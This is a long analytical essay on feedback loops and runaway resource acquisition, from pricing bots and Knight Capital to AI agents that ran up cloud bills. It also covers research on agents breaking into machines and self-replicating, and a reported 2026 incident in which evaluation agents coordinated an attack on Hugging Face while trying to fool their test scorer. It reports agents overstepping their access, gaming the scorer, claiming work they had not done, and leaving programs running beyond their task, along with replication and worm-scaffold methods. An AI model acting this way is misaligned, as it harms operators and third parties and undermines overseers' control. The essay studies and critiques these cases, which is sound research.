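Positive feedback means that a change causes more change in the same direction. Two programs can create it by accident if each reacts to the other's output. Suppose one program multiplies a number by a, and the other multiplies the result by b. Each round then multiplies the number by a × b, so the number grows only if a × b is above one. The same threshold applies to a worm's reproduction number.

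Such growth usually slows or stops because customers stop buying as a price climbs, a trader runs out of cash, or a company caps its spending. But these limits work only if they affect what the programs do. A program that sets prices based only on a competitor's price will keep raising them even if nobody buys.

That happened on Amazon in 2011 to *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes finding used copies from $35.54 and two new ones at more than $1.7 million each. Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's. Some hours later, the other seller raised its price to 1.270589 times the first's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by

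0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

so they rose by about 27 percent a day and doubled in just under three days. The dearer copy cost $3,536,675.57 on the second day that Eisen watched. Eight more rounds bring that figure to within $50 of the peak, $23,698,655.93. If the climb began at around $135, it took about 51 rounds, or seven weeks.

Each rule made some sense on its own. Eisen thought the first seller wanted to slightly undercut its rival. The other seller perhaps didn't own the book and planned to buy the rival's copy if an order came in, so it needed a margin. Neither program checked whether the price was reasonable. On April 19 the first seller's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed, and the other program's rule then lowered its price to $134.97.

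This growth passes the feedback test and nobody intended it, but only the asking prices grew. Apparently nobody bought the book at those prices, so neither seller had more money to spend at the peak than at the start. Even a sale would not have helped the programs keep running, because they could only change prices.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, a faulty program at the US stockbroker Knight Capital acquired things of value. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US stock market regulator, traces the fault to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its old functions used to count the shares traded and stop when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program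 and didn't test whether the old function still worked.

In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on the old function, so orders meant for the new code started the old function on the eighth server. Without its counter, the function could not detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the program sending them.

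A fault caused Knight to make 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In 74 others, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have and would need to buy back. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

Knight lost money partly because large trades move prices against the trader. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10 percent. As a buyer accumulates shares, it pushes up the price, so it pays more for each further share and gets less when it has to sell them all.

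The program also lacked the kind of feedback that drove the book prices. Its pace depended on how many customer orders came in and how many servers had the fault, and the shares it bought did not help it buy more. It could keep going because a broker can trade on credit and pay later. Knight's $6.65 billion in positions shows that a steady process can become very large in under an hour if it has enough credit, so size and speed alone are not enough to establish that a process has feedback.

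People were slow to stop the trading at Knight. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and staff did not usually read them. No program enforced the $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares. Senior staff saw the positions pile up at the opening. To try to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which started the old function on those servers too. Knight had no written instructions for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

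### The flash crash and a five-second pause

US share prices plunged on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, by staff of the CFTC (the US futures regulator) and the SEC, begins its account with a large fund that wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion and tied to an index of large US companies. The fund used a program that aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

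This rule made the program's rate of selling depend on how much everyone else traded. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, although their purchases exceeded their sales by only about 200. The selling program did not distinguish this trading from real demand, so it sold faster as trading increased.

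In a simplified calculation, such a loop would sustain itself if each contract the program sold caused about 11 trades, because 9 percent of 11 is about one more contract to sell. With fewer trades, the extra selling would die away. Falling prices would normally damp the process by attracting buyers, but the sudden fall had led many firms' automated systems to stop trading, which removed this damping.

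At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard called a circuit breaker paused trading in the contract for five seconds at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Buyers came back and the price started to rise. The fund's program kept selling for several minutes after the pause without causing another collapse, so stopping the loop did not require switching off the program that had fed it. But the pause did not cover individual stocks, many of which kept falling for some minutes afterward.

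The selling program accumulated nothing because it was designed to sell off contracts. Other traders gained or lost large sums, but one side's loss on a trade was the other's gain. The crash is better evidence of how automated rules interact, and of how quickly safeguards have to act, than of how programs acquire resources.

### Agents that ran up bills

AI agents have caused similar faults on cloud accounts, where owners pay for computing as they use it. The evidence is weaker than for Knight because no regulator has investigated these cases. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security consultancy, describes one case at an unnamed financial company, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) summarizes it. No attacker was involved. An agent that corrected discrepancies in the company's accounts came across a corrupted value. The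 tool it used to fix the record failed, and the agent kept retrying. It made more than 15,000 paid requests in under an hour, costing about $50,000, and disrupted live transactions.

The agent persistently pursued its task goal, which is a fair example of task pressure. But each request cost about $3.30 and gave the agent nothing it could use for the next one.

In another case the agent did obtain computing power. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent that tried to join DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practise internet engineering. Its operator wanted an index of the network and had given it access to an Amazon cloud account. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent rented five large machines, then duplicated them by repeating the setup several times. The operator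 noticed about a day later, when the charges reached a credit card. The bill was $6,531.30, which Amazon later reduced to $1,894. DN42 members estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough.

Lan Tian is a member of the network and published the chat logs, so this is close to a first-hand account, though from the network's side of the conversation. Kelly points out that it gives two slightly different totals and that the cause of the bill differed from what the agent had described. Members of DN42 also set out to confuse the agent and waste its traffic, so they may have caused some of the waste. It seems clear that an agent with a modest job obtained far more compute than it needed and that its operator learned this from a card charge. The agent got the extra machines by repeating a step, and they did not bring in money or open other accounts.

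Loops between agents can also be cheap. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers prompted two agents to relay each other's messages, and the agents kept replying for at least nine days, until their owner intervened. They used about 60,000 tokens, less text than a typical novel. In the same experiments, an agent that was supposed to monitor something started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. The programs cost little, but they matter more for runaway acquisition than the $50,000 bill does, because they could keep using the owner's machine after the agent had finished.

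Compounding costs are harder to document. In a story that spread in November 2025, four agents together ran up bills of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 in successive weeks after two of them got stuck asking each other for clarification. But the loop reportedly lasted 11 days, which doesn't fit four weeks of bills, so the story is poor evidence that costs compounded.

### What would turn a loop into acquisition

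| Process | What it drew on | What it gained | Pace | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book prices | Nothing, as changing a price was free | Nothing | Up 27% a day | Probably a person, after weeks |
| Knight Capital | The firm's credit | Shares and obligations, at a large loss | $460 million lost in 45 minutes | Staff |
| Flash crash | The fund's contracts and other traders' money | Nothing overall | Minutes | A circuit breaker |
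| Accounting agent | The company's cloud account | Nothing | $50,000 in under an hour | Someone noticed |
| DN42 agent | The operator's credit card | Machines it did not need | $6,531 in about a day | The operator, after the card charge |

The book prices show the clearest compounding in the table, and raising them cost nothing. Knight and the two agents paid for every step with somebody else's money and didn't replace it. A loop like that can do great damage, but it can't grow beyond what the account can fund.

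To become acquisition, a loop has to get back more than it spends, in a form that it can spend again. Suppose an agent starts with $1,000 and recovers a share k of whatever it spends in each round. If k is zero, it spends $1,000 and stops. If k is 0.9, it spends $1,000, then $900, then $810, and so on, for a total of

$1,000 / (1 − 0.9) = $10,000

before the money runs out. An agent that recovers most of its costs is therefore a longer-lasting fault, but still a temporary one. If k is 1.1, the sums grow by 10 percent a round and the account never runs dry. For the accounting agent k was zero, and Knight's program recovered less than it spent.

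As with the mining botnet whose operators had disappeared, even a profitable loop doesn't grow unless something reinvests the proceeds. The agent could do this if it is allowed to spend its earnings, or an automatic rule set up by its owner could.

An owner can accidentally keep an agent running as if it were profitable. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent that earned nothing, but whose account charged its owner's card another $1,000 whenever the balance reached zero, so an empty account no longer stopped it. Large budgets also make running out of money a weaker limit. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million on Anthropic's Claude for a coding project and that nobody noticed for nearly five months. The spending may not have come from a loop, but a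 loop that cost as much could have gone unnoticed for as long.

A brake saves more money the sooner it acts. At its average pace, the accounting agent would have used up a prepaid $1,000 in a little over a minute. A warning based on the bill would have come far too late, since Amazon's cloud billing data can be 24 hours behind, according to InfoQ. The same cloud service records the start of a new machine within minutes, so an alarm on that event could have caught the DN42 agent much sooner. Doubling the delay doubles the loss from a steady loop and more than doubles it from a compounding one, because the amount at risk grows during the delay.

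A bill of similar size can also come from successful acquisition. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that was charged $14,000 for a single day after thieves stole its cloud keys and used them to run Claude. Thieves can resell such access almost at once and could use the income to steal more keys. The accounting agent's spending involved no such buyer. The theft does not show that agents would find buyers or a purpose by themselves, because people supplied both.

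These cases are also a biased sample. People investigate a loop when it produces an absurd price or a large bill, and they leave a profitable one running. Eisen doubted that the fly book was the only upward price spiral on Amazon. If two pricing programs had raised a book's price by 20 percent and stopped there, with customers still buying, both sellers would have earned more and neither would have had a reason to investigate. The owners in the earlier example of agents that sell services to one another would have no reason to investigate either.

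## Whether AI agents can copy themselves when told to

Pricing programs cannot copy themselves, and ordinary worms can enter machines only through the security holes they were programmed to use. An agent built on a language model might be able to copy itself and adapt to unfamiliar machines, because it can read an error message and try something else. Several groups have told agents to copy themselves or spread, then counted how often they succeeded. In 2026 agents often succeeded, and some of their copies made further copies. But the researchers made the machines easy to enter, and nobody tried to remove the copies.

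A full copy of an agent consists of the model's weights, the scaffold and the instructions, all running on another machine. The studies differ in how much of this the agents had to copy and how much the researchers supplied, which is why people disagree about whether a result counts as self-replication.

### The tests of 2023 to 2025

METR's 2023 pilot tested separate skills instead of the whole process. Models have improved so much since then that its scores are now mainly of historical interest.

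In late 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) had copied themselves when told to. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a forum post about the study, gives success rates of 50 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 90 percent for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. An attempt counted as a success if the model made a running copy of itself on a separate file system. The post notes that both models were weaker than the best models at the time and that the study's statistics had gaps. In a 2025 follow-up, the Fudan team found that 11 of 32 models could copy themselves.

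The agents in these tests only had to copy files they could already read and then start the copies, which is ordinary system administration. It was notable in 2024 that a language model could do this unaided, but it's a small part of spreading. The agents did not have to break into another computer or pay for one.

RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, covers more of the process. It tests four abilities separately, from obtaining resources to keeping access to new machines. The *RepliBench* paper describes 86 tasks in 20 families. According to the institute's summary, the researchers ran the tasks in a closed environment and, where possible, simulated outside services such as cloud providers.

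The models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency payments. None passed the kind of identity check that financial companies use, and they had trouble setting up lasting copies and getting model weights past realistic protections. The best model scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 when given only the hardest versions.

Those scores are more generous than they look, because they count a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds only 7 percent of the time would pass the 50 percent mark, if its attempts are independent:

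1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

This is a fair way to score an agent that can keep trying unnoticed, but not one whose first failure would alert somebody. But the scores may also understate what the models could do, because some models refused after noticing that they were in a simulation, or reported finishing tasks on which they had taken no action.

The institute concluded that a model probably cannot replicate unless it can do all the parts, and that even then it might fail to put them together.

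*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review, rates autonomous replication "weakly plausible" on the 2025 Fudan evidence and "weakly implausible" on the RepliBench evidence. The results conflict less than these ratings suggest, because the Fudan team tested a fairly easy task and RepliBench tested many parts of a harder one. The review correctly concludes that neither study showed sustained replication past a realistic series of obstacles.

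Later tests have superseded RepliBench's finding that agents struggle to set up copies on new machines. But the main tests of 2026 did not repeat the identity check or include the protections that companies place around their own models.

### From 6 percent to 81 percent

In May 2026, Palisade Research tested whether agents could break into other machines and replicate there when told to. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which took place in an isolated environment. The researchers had planted one of four kinds of security flaw in the target. To succeed, an agent had to find the flaw, get in, and leave a model running there with a copy of its scaffold and prompt.

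| Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |

Claude Opus 4 dates from May 2025, so the best score rose from 6 to 81 percent in about a year. A smaller improvement in reliability at each step of the task can produce a jump like this. Suppose an agent must get ten steps right to copy itself. If it gets each step right 75 percent of the time, it succeeds in about 6 percent of attempts, because 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06. At 98 percent per step, it succeeds in about 82 percent.

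The 81 percent needs a qualification, because Claude Opus 4.6 installed a Qwen model rather than a copy of itself. The Decoder, a technology news site, explains that Claude and GPT agents cannot reach their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers. The researchers therefore had them install Qwen. Any further copying would be done by the Qwen agents, with Qwen's abilities.

If each copy makes one attempt on each of n machines, the average number of new copies is n times the success rate. To average more than one new copy, it needs two machines at a success rate of 81 percent, four at 33 percent (the best Qwen result), and 17 at 6 percent. Air and colleagues report that a successful copy can repeat the process against a new target, but whether the number of copies grows also depends on how many suitable targets each one can find before somebody removes it.

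The new agents run on Qwen rather than Claude, which is a good reason not to call the Claude result self-replication. The substitution is still a concern for control, because no company can withdraw Qwen's weights. A developer could shut down the Claude agent that started the process and leave its Qwen successors running.

### A week on a simulated company network

A team led from the University of Toronto then tested an agent on a whole network (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*). The network was isolated and had 33 virtual machines, including servers, office computers and smart devices. In each of 15 runs, the researchers released one agent with the objective of taking over as many machines as possible and left it alone for seven days. The agent used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-center graphics chip.

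On average, the agent and its copies gained full control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70 percent) and started working copies on 20.4 (62 percent). The longest chains of copies reached seven generations. The paper reports that the agent and its copies took over 73.8 percent of the network, but this appears to be 23.1 divided by the 31.3 flaws they correctly identified.

Single attempts to take over a machine succeeded only 44 percent of the time. When they failed, the agent had usually chosen a sensible approach but made a mistake in the code. The worm could still spread despite these failures because other copies tried again. If attempts were independent, at least one of two would succeed about 69 percent of the time, and at least one of five about 94 percent. Some machines resisted repeated attempts, so the real benefit of retrying was smaller.

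The agent relied heavily on the researchers' software. Guan and colleagues found that models of this size forget passwords they have discovered and repeat methods that have already failed. Their scaffold therefore divides an attack into phases, checks that each phase is complete before the next begins, and forces the agent to drop an approach that keeps failing. It gives each call to the model one narrow task and only the information needed for it. Ready-made tools also handle most of the copying, because the model made too many errors doing it alone. With those tools, 88 percent of successful takeovers led to a running copy.

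In this design, a model that could not have stuck to an objective for a week took part in a week-long campaign because ordinary software stored the objective. The incoherence argument is therefore weaker for a model inside a scaffold that corrects it when it drifts. But people wrote this scaffold to make the worm spread, and the result is fairly close to the "worm with a planner attached" that Casanova-Mazet described.

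The paper presents the worm as powered by stolen computing, but the main runs did not fully test this. The researchers had 30 graphics chips and wanted to run several networks at once, so they used a shared pool of chips to generate the model's answers for all the copies. In separate tests on machines with their own chips, the worm set up the model and launched a copy in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8 percent). The agents could therefore spread through a network and set themselves up on captured hardware, but no run showed them spreading for a week on captured hardware alone. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the worm look faster than it would be.

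The number of copies rose in a roughly straight line at first, then slowed once only the harder machines were left. If every copy had made new copies at a constant rate, the line would have curved upward, as it did for the Code Red worm. A network of 33 machines may be too small to show such a curve, but the runs are not evidence that an AI worm's growth compounds.

They are better evidence that agents can adapt. Three of the machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. Given published information about these flaws, the agents gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An ordinary worm would have needed a new version from its author, as Conficker did. The agents did not discover unknown flaws in this test, so owners who install repairs quickly would still have some protection, though they would have less time to do so.

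### Copies without a data center

A worm that needs data-center chips can spread to few machines. In October 2026, two Anthropic researchers asked whether cheap household devices would be enough. Their paper, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), reports several separate experiments, and much of the confusion about the study comes from treating them as one.

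In the first, they tested whether a small model could get another model running on unfamiliar hardware. An agent with 9 billion parameters succeeded on eight of nine types of device. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, the agent was a Qwen model and it installed a version of Llama, so this was not literally self-copying either.

The second experiment tested whether a larger model could run on very cheap devices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the researchers themselves split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory, far too little to hold the model alone.

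The model produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, it takes about 43 minutes to write 1,000 tokens, or roughly two pages of text, and almost six days to write 200,000. It also stops if one of its boxes is switched off, unless another box holds the same piece of the model. If each box is available 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are available together only 46 percent of the time (0.95¹⁵).

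华尔街见闻 repeats the researchers' estimate for Kimwolf, a real botnet that infected more than 2 million devices at its peak, many of them TV boxes. In groups of 15, such devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model. The article puts their combined output at 80,000 tokens a second, about as much as 40 high-end data-center chips produce. At the measured rate of 0.39 tokens a second per copy, the total would be about 52,000. The test boxes also shared one local network, while boxes in different homes would communicate over slower connections. Even a very large botnet like this would therefore have modest computing power, though nobody could turn it off from one place.

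The third experiment tested replication. The researchers set up eight cloud machines to behave like Android devices, put a worm on one, and told it to find the others, copy itself to them and start a working model on each. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and, according to Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), seven in the other.

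The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes two limits that Zhou and Freeman acknowledge. First, the machines could be entered without a login, so the result is an upper bound on real-world success. Second, GLM-5.2 directed the copying from a separate server because the simulated devices were too small to run it, and it installed an 8-billion-parameter Llama on them instead. Judging by how the smaller models did in the same test, the models left on the eight machines would have been too weak to continue if somebody had switched off the server.

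Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents were told to spread, and that the targets required no password. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo, a journalist at The Register, raised similar objections. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, thought the study was a useful reminder to watch for thresholds in ability.

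Kurtzer is right that no model in the test spread itself from device to device. But Zhou and Freeman's title only says that models "may be" capable of this, and the test shows that an open-weight model can coordinate a long series of steps without help. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

### Notes from one generation to the next

Another Anthropic experiment bears on whether agents can inherit useful traits through text. When an agent failed to set up a model on a device, the researchers' software started a new agent and gave it its predecessors' notes, error messages and attempted strategies. The first generation succeeded 45 percent of the time and later generations between 61 and 84 percent, although the model's weights never changed.

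This supports the idea that small text files can carry an advantage from one agent to its successors. The process is more efficient than natural selection under Lewontin's conditions, because each agent can deliberately record what it has learned instead of waiting for a helpful mutation. But the software determined what to pass on and when to start again. The task also had a clear test of success, so the notes didn't have to preserve a vague objective through many changes of context.

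The researchers also gave the small model a much stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.8. This did not help, according to 华尔街见闻, because the small model could not come up with useful questions. If this holds more widely, a detailed record of earlier failures may help networked agents more than access to a stronger agent.

### How soon and how fast

Zhou and Freeman estimate that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2's performance on their test by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their past rate. They call the estimate rough. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), published in November, reports a test in which 34 models were asked to write a self-copying program. A program passed if a copy of its copy still worked. Five leading models succeeded, as did two open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters, Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. But none of the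 18 models that the researchers ran in compressed form on their own machines succeeded.

The two successes suggest that models of about this size are close to the threshold for writing the code. They don't show whether the forecast is right, because writing a self-copying program is a different task from finding and entering other machines. The compressed models may have failed because they were small, because compression had damaged them, or for both reasons.

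Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. At one doubling every three days, one infected device would become a million in about two months, which is far slower than Code Red. If the three-day figure assumes that nobody cleans the devices, defenders could stop the growth by cleaning each one within 3 / ln 2 ≈ 4.3 days on average. But many owners of cheap TV boxes would never notice anything wrong. The doubling time is also an estimate, because Zhou and Freeman have not observed such an outbreak.

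### What the researchers made easy

The three studies of 2026 supplied different parts of the process:

| | How agents got in | Which model ended up on the new machine | Where the directing model ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues | A planted flaw | Qwen, including when Claude or GPT did the copying | On the new machine, for each copy that continued |
| Guan and colleagues | At least one planted flaw on every machine | The worm's own open-weight model, in the separate test | In a shared pool, in the main runs |
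| Zhou and Freeman | An entrance with no login | An 8-billion-parameter Llama | On a separate server |

Researchers cannot release a worm on real companies, so planting flaws is a reasonable choice for an experiment. Each flaw in the Toronto network was realistic, but as Guan and colleagues acknowledge, it was unrealistic for every machine to have one. Palisade has built a public simulator that projects what would happen if agents were as effective outside the laboratory, but experiments with planted flaws cannot show whether they would be.

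The lack of defenders has a larger effect. In the earlier model of an outbreak, a worm spreads when b × s is larger than r. In the Toronto runs, every machine was open at the start (s = 1), and nobody was trying to raise the removal rate r above zero. If nobody removes it, even a slow worm will keep spreading until it runs out of open machines. The runs therefore give evidence about the infection rate b, but they cannot show whether the worm's reproduction number would be above one on a real network.

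If every machine on a test network has a usable flaw, each copy of an agent might take over one machine a day. On a real network, perhaps one machine in 20 has such a flaw. If the agent spends a day on each of the others before giving up, each copy takes over one machine every 20 days, and the worm grows only if copies survive longer than that on average. A worm whose infections lasted only about two days, as Mozi's did, would quickly die out. An agent that could recognize hopeless targets in minutes would spread much faster, so the result depends on how quickly it can rule them out, which a network full of planted flaws barely tests.

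Guan and colleagues argue that these limits do not affect their main finding, that AI reasoning, self-replication and stolen computing can combine into a self-sustaining process. Their study makes such a process plausible but does not demonstrate it, because a self-sustaining process must replace its losses and the worm had hardly any to replace. But the researchers deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide, so a criminal's version might survive longer.

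The size of a model's weights is less of an obstacle to copying than it used to be. An 8-billion-parameter model compressed to 5 gigabytes would take about seven minutes to send over a 100-megabit-per-second connection, though a much larger model could take most of a day. 华尔街见闻 notes that such a transfer should still be noticeable, since a TV box does not normally send gigabytes to neighboring devices.

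But models small enough to copy easily between computers are also less capable. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes putting a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters (768 megabytes) on the cheap computer that controls some of Saxton's home lights. Told to use three listed devices, the model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This is one anecdote about an old and very small model, but it suggests that a model that fits easily on a household device may be far from able to carry out a break-in. The Anthropic forecast depends on such small models becoming able to do so.

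### What the instruction supplies

Whether agents start to replicate depends on how likely they are to try and how likely they are to succeed if they do. In these tests, the instruction makes an attempt almost certain, so the results almost entirely measure how often agents succeed when they try. The Decoder notes that Palisade's experiment tested the ability to self-replicate, not the propensity. Kurtzer correctly objects that the Anthropic agents were following orders, but this does not count against the study as a test of ability.

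Suppose an agent succeeds in 81 percent of its attempts to copy itself, but makes an attempt in only one run in 100,000. A million runs would then produce about eight copies, compared with none if agents never try. The 81 percent success rate doesn't measure how often agents try, and success on easy machines probably overstates success elsewhere.

The instruction also gives the agents a stable goal, which the agents in the main question lack. Palisade's agents copied their prompt along with their scaffold, so each new copy started with the same objective as its parent. The Toronto scaffold kept the objective of spreading in place for a week. Both setups therefore satisfy the persistence premise, even though the goal is stored in the prompt and scaffold instead of the model. An agent with only a task goal, such as fixing a bug, would have no objective of spreading to pass on unless copying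 itself helped with the task.

A single instruction could still be enough to start a lineage, because each copy carries the instruction with it. Models also seem willing to help. In the November test, 33 of 34 models complied when asked to write a self-copying program. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, because its provider's filter blocked the request. A criminal or a careless researcher could therefore supply the goal once and then lose control of the copies. Even if nobody intended the later growth, it would result from a lasting goal that a person had written.

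The AI Security Institute suggested in 2025 that the main barrier to AI systems escaping human control might be a lack of ability rather than a lack of motivation. It based this on experiments in which models tried to disable oversight or copy their weights elsewhere in scenarios that researchers had set up. The suggestion was then hard to test on agents in ordinary use, because an agent that could not replicate would show little sign of whether it was inclined to. Some agents can now replicate on easy machines, so whether they try to without being asked would be evidence of their inclination.

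## What AI agents have acquired without being told to

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the closest AI agents are known to have come to runaway acquisition, because nobody told them to attack and each thing they gained helped them gain the next. Most of the agents took part for only a few days, but they were all taking the same test, so it is debatable whether they lacked a shared goal. Smaller incidents and experiments help distinguish what was specific to that test from what agents do more generally.

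### From a request for help to 41 servers

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, after an outage, and launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone on one task from ExploitGym. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The others ran on the publicly available model GPT-5.6 Sol, with some of its usual safeguards switched off.

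On the evening of July 8, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a request for help in the service the agents used to install software. Greenblatt reports that within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never took part. Even if it launched only 20,000, the 1,200 on the message board were just 6 percent of them. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined it.

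Most of what the agents gained was access. On July 10, one agent found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet (14, by OpenAI's count) and posted them for the others. Over the next three days, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private network, code storage and internal messaging, and copied four private collections of code. They went from one server to administrator-level control in several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours.

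The losses look smaller in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the company published on July 16, before it knew whose agents had attacked. The company reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no tampering with public models and datasets. Both accounts can be true because the agents could reach much more than they took.

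The agents also used other people's machines and accounts. They ran the attack from a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company, and stored files in a user's account at a company that OpenAI does not name. This gave them computing power and storage, not money. The extra computing power was useful for running commands, but the language models still ran on OpenAI's machines.

### How the access grew

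For about three days, the agents' access passed the feedback test, because credentials opened servers that held more credentials. The published figures are totals for the whole attack, so they do not show whether access grew at a constant rate or in a few large jumps. The timeline suggests jumps, since the agents made little progress on July 10, then broke through twice on July 11.

Unlike a worm, which copies itself, the agents on the board depended on OpenAI to start more of them, though they could recruit others that were already running. In the first three hours 53 agents posted, but only 23 more did so in the next three, and the pace of messages fell from about 400 an hour to about 255. The board grew much larger only when OpenAI launched new sets of agents on July 10 and 11.

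Greenblatt thinks the agents together reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. One reason is that an agent's run ended when it submitted its work, so only the others could learn from what happened next. But the agents never achieved their main aim, which was to find a general way to fool the test's scorer. The investigators also could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. At times the agents got in one another's way. One complained on the board that another's programs were blocking its queue and that requests to pause had been ignored.

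A controlled comparison in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that agents who pool their work benefit mainly from being able to choose where to search. The researchers told 45 agents with a shared forum to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten per million. Agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million. But roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the parts of the software where the separate agents had been told to look. Within those parts, the two methods were about equally efficient. Like the group in this experiment, the agents on the Hugging Face message board could choose where to search.

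In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation suggests that groups of rogue agents may tend to have ambitious goals. One possible explanation is that agents in a group can pool their efforts. Breaking into a large company is a poor use of one agent's limited budget if its only goal is to pass a test, but it may look worthwhile if hundreds of agents share the work and would all benefit.

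### Whether they shared a goal

The Hugging Face agents had no lasting goal in the sense that each had its own task and stopped running when it submitted its work or used up its budget. Some runs lasted for days, but none of the main organizers stayed from beginning to end. The successor that received the board founder's notes assigned work to hundreds of other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this successor. But it was not one of the main organizers of the attack on Hugging Face, and its run ended while the attack was still going on.

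The best objection is that almost all the agents wanted to pass the same test. Of the 100 that joined in the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. That was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. A way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task, so these agents had an obvious reason to work together to find one. OpenAI gave each new set of agents the same aim of passing the test.

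The objection is right about how the attack started, but it explains less of what some agents did later. Of the 100 agents, 66 had a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials, 44 were exploring opportunistically, 25 were following an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. (An agent could have several motives.) Many had no clear idea of how the attack would help them. OpenAI found that some stopped considering their own tasks and began to seek access, information and credentials that might help the group. One of them wrote in its reasoning that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Another agreed to end its run early for an experiment when the others urged it to, although it had most of its budget left.

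The agents first wanted access to pass the test, and some then pursued it when it no longer helped them pass. This kind of drift would worry someone who thinks agents can accumulate resources without a stable goal. But the motives are the least reliable part of the evidence, and agents that wanted credentials for the group may still have hoped the group would find a way to pass. We can't tell from a count of motives which agents would have continued if the test had been called off.

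The whole investigation had other limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information, although the investigators say that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. They had about 1,300 records of agents' runs, most extremely long, so agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. Greenblatt reports that these agents made errors the investigators did not notice for some time, might have exaggerated how impressive the coordination was, and could have lied without being caught.

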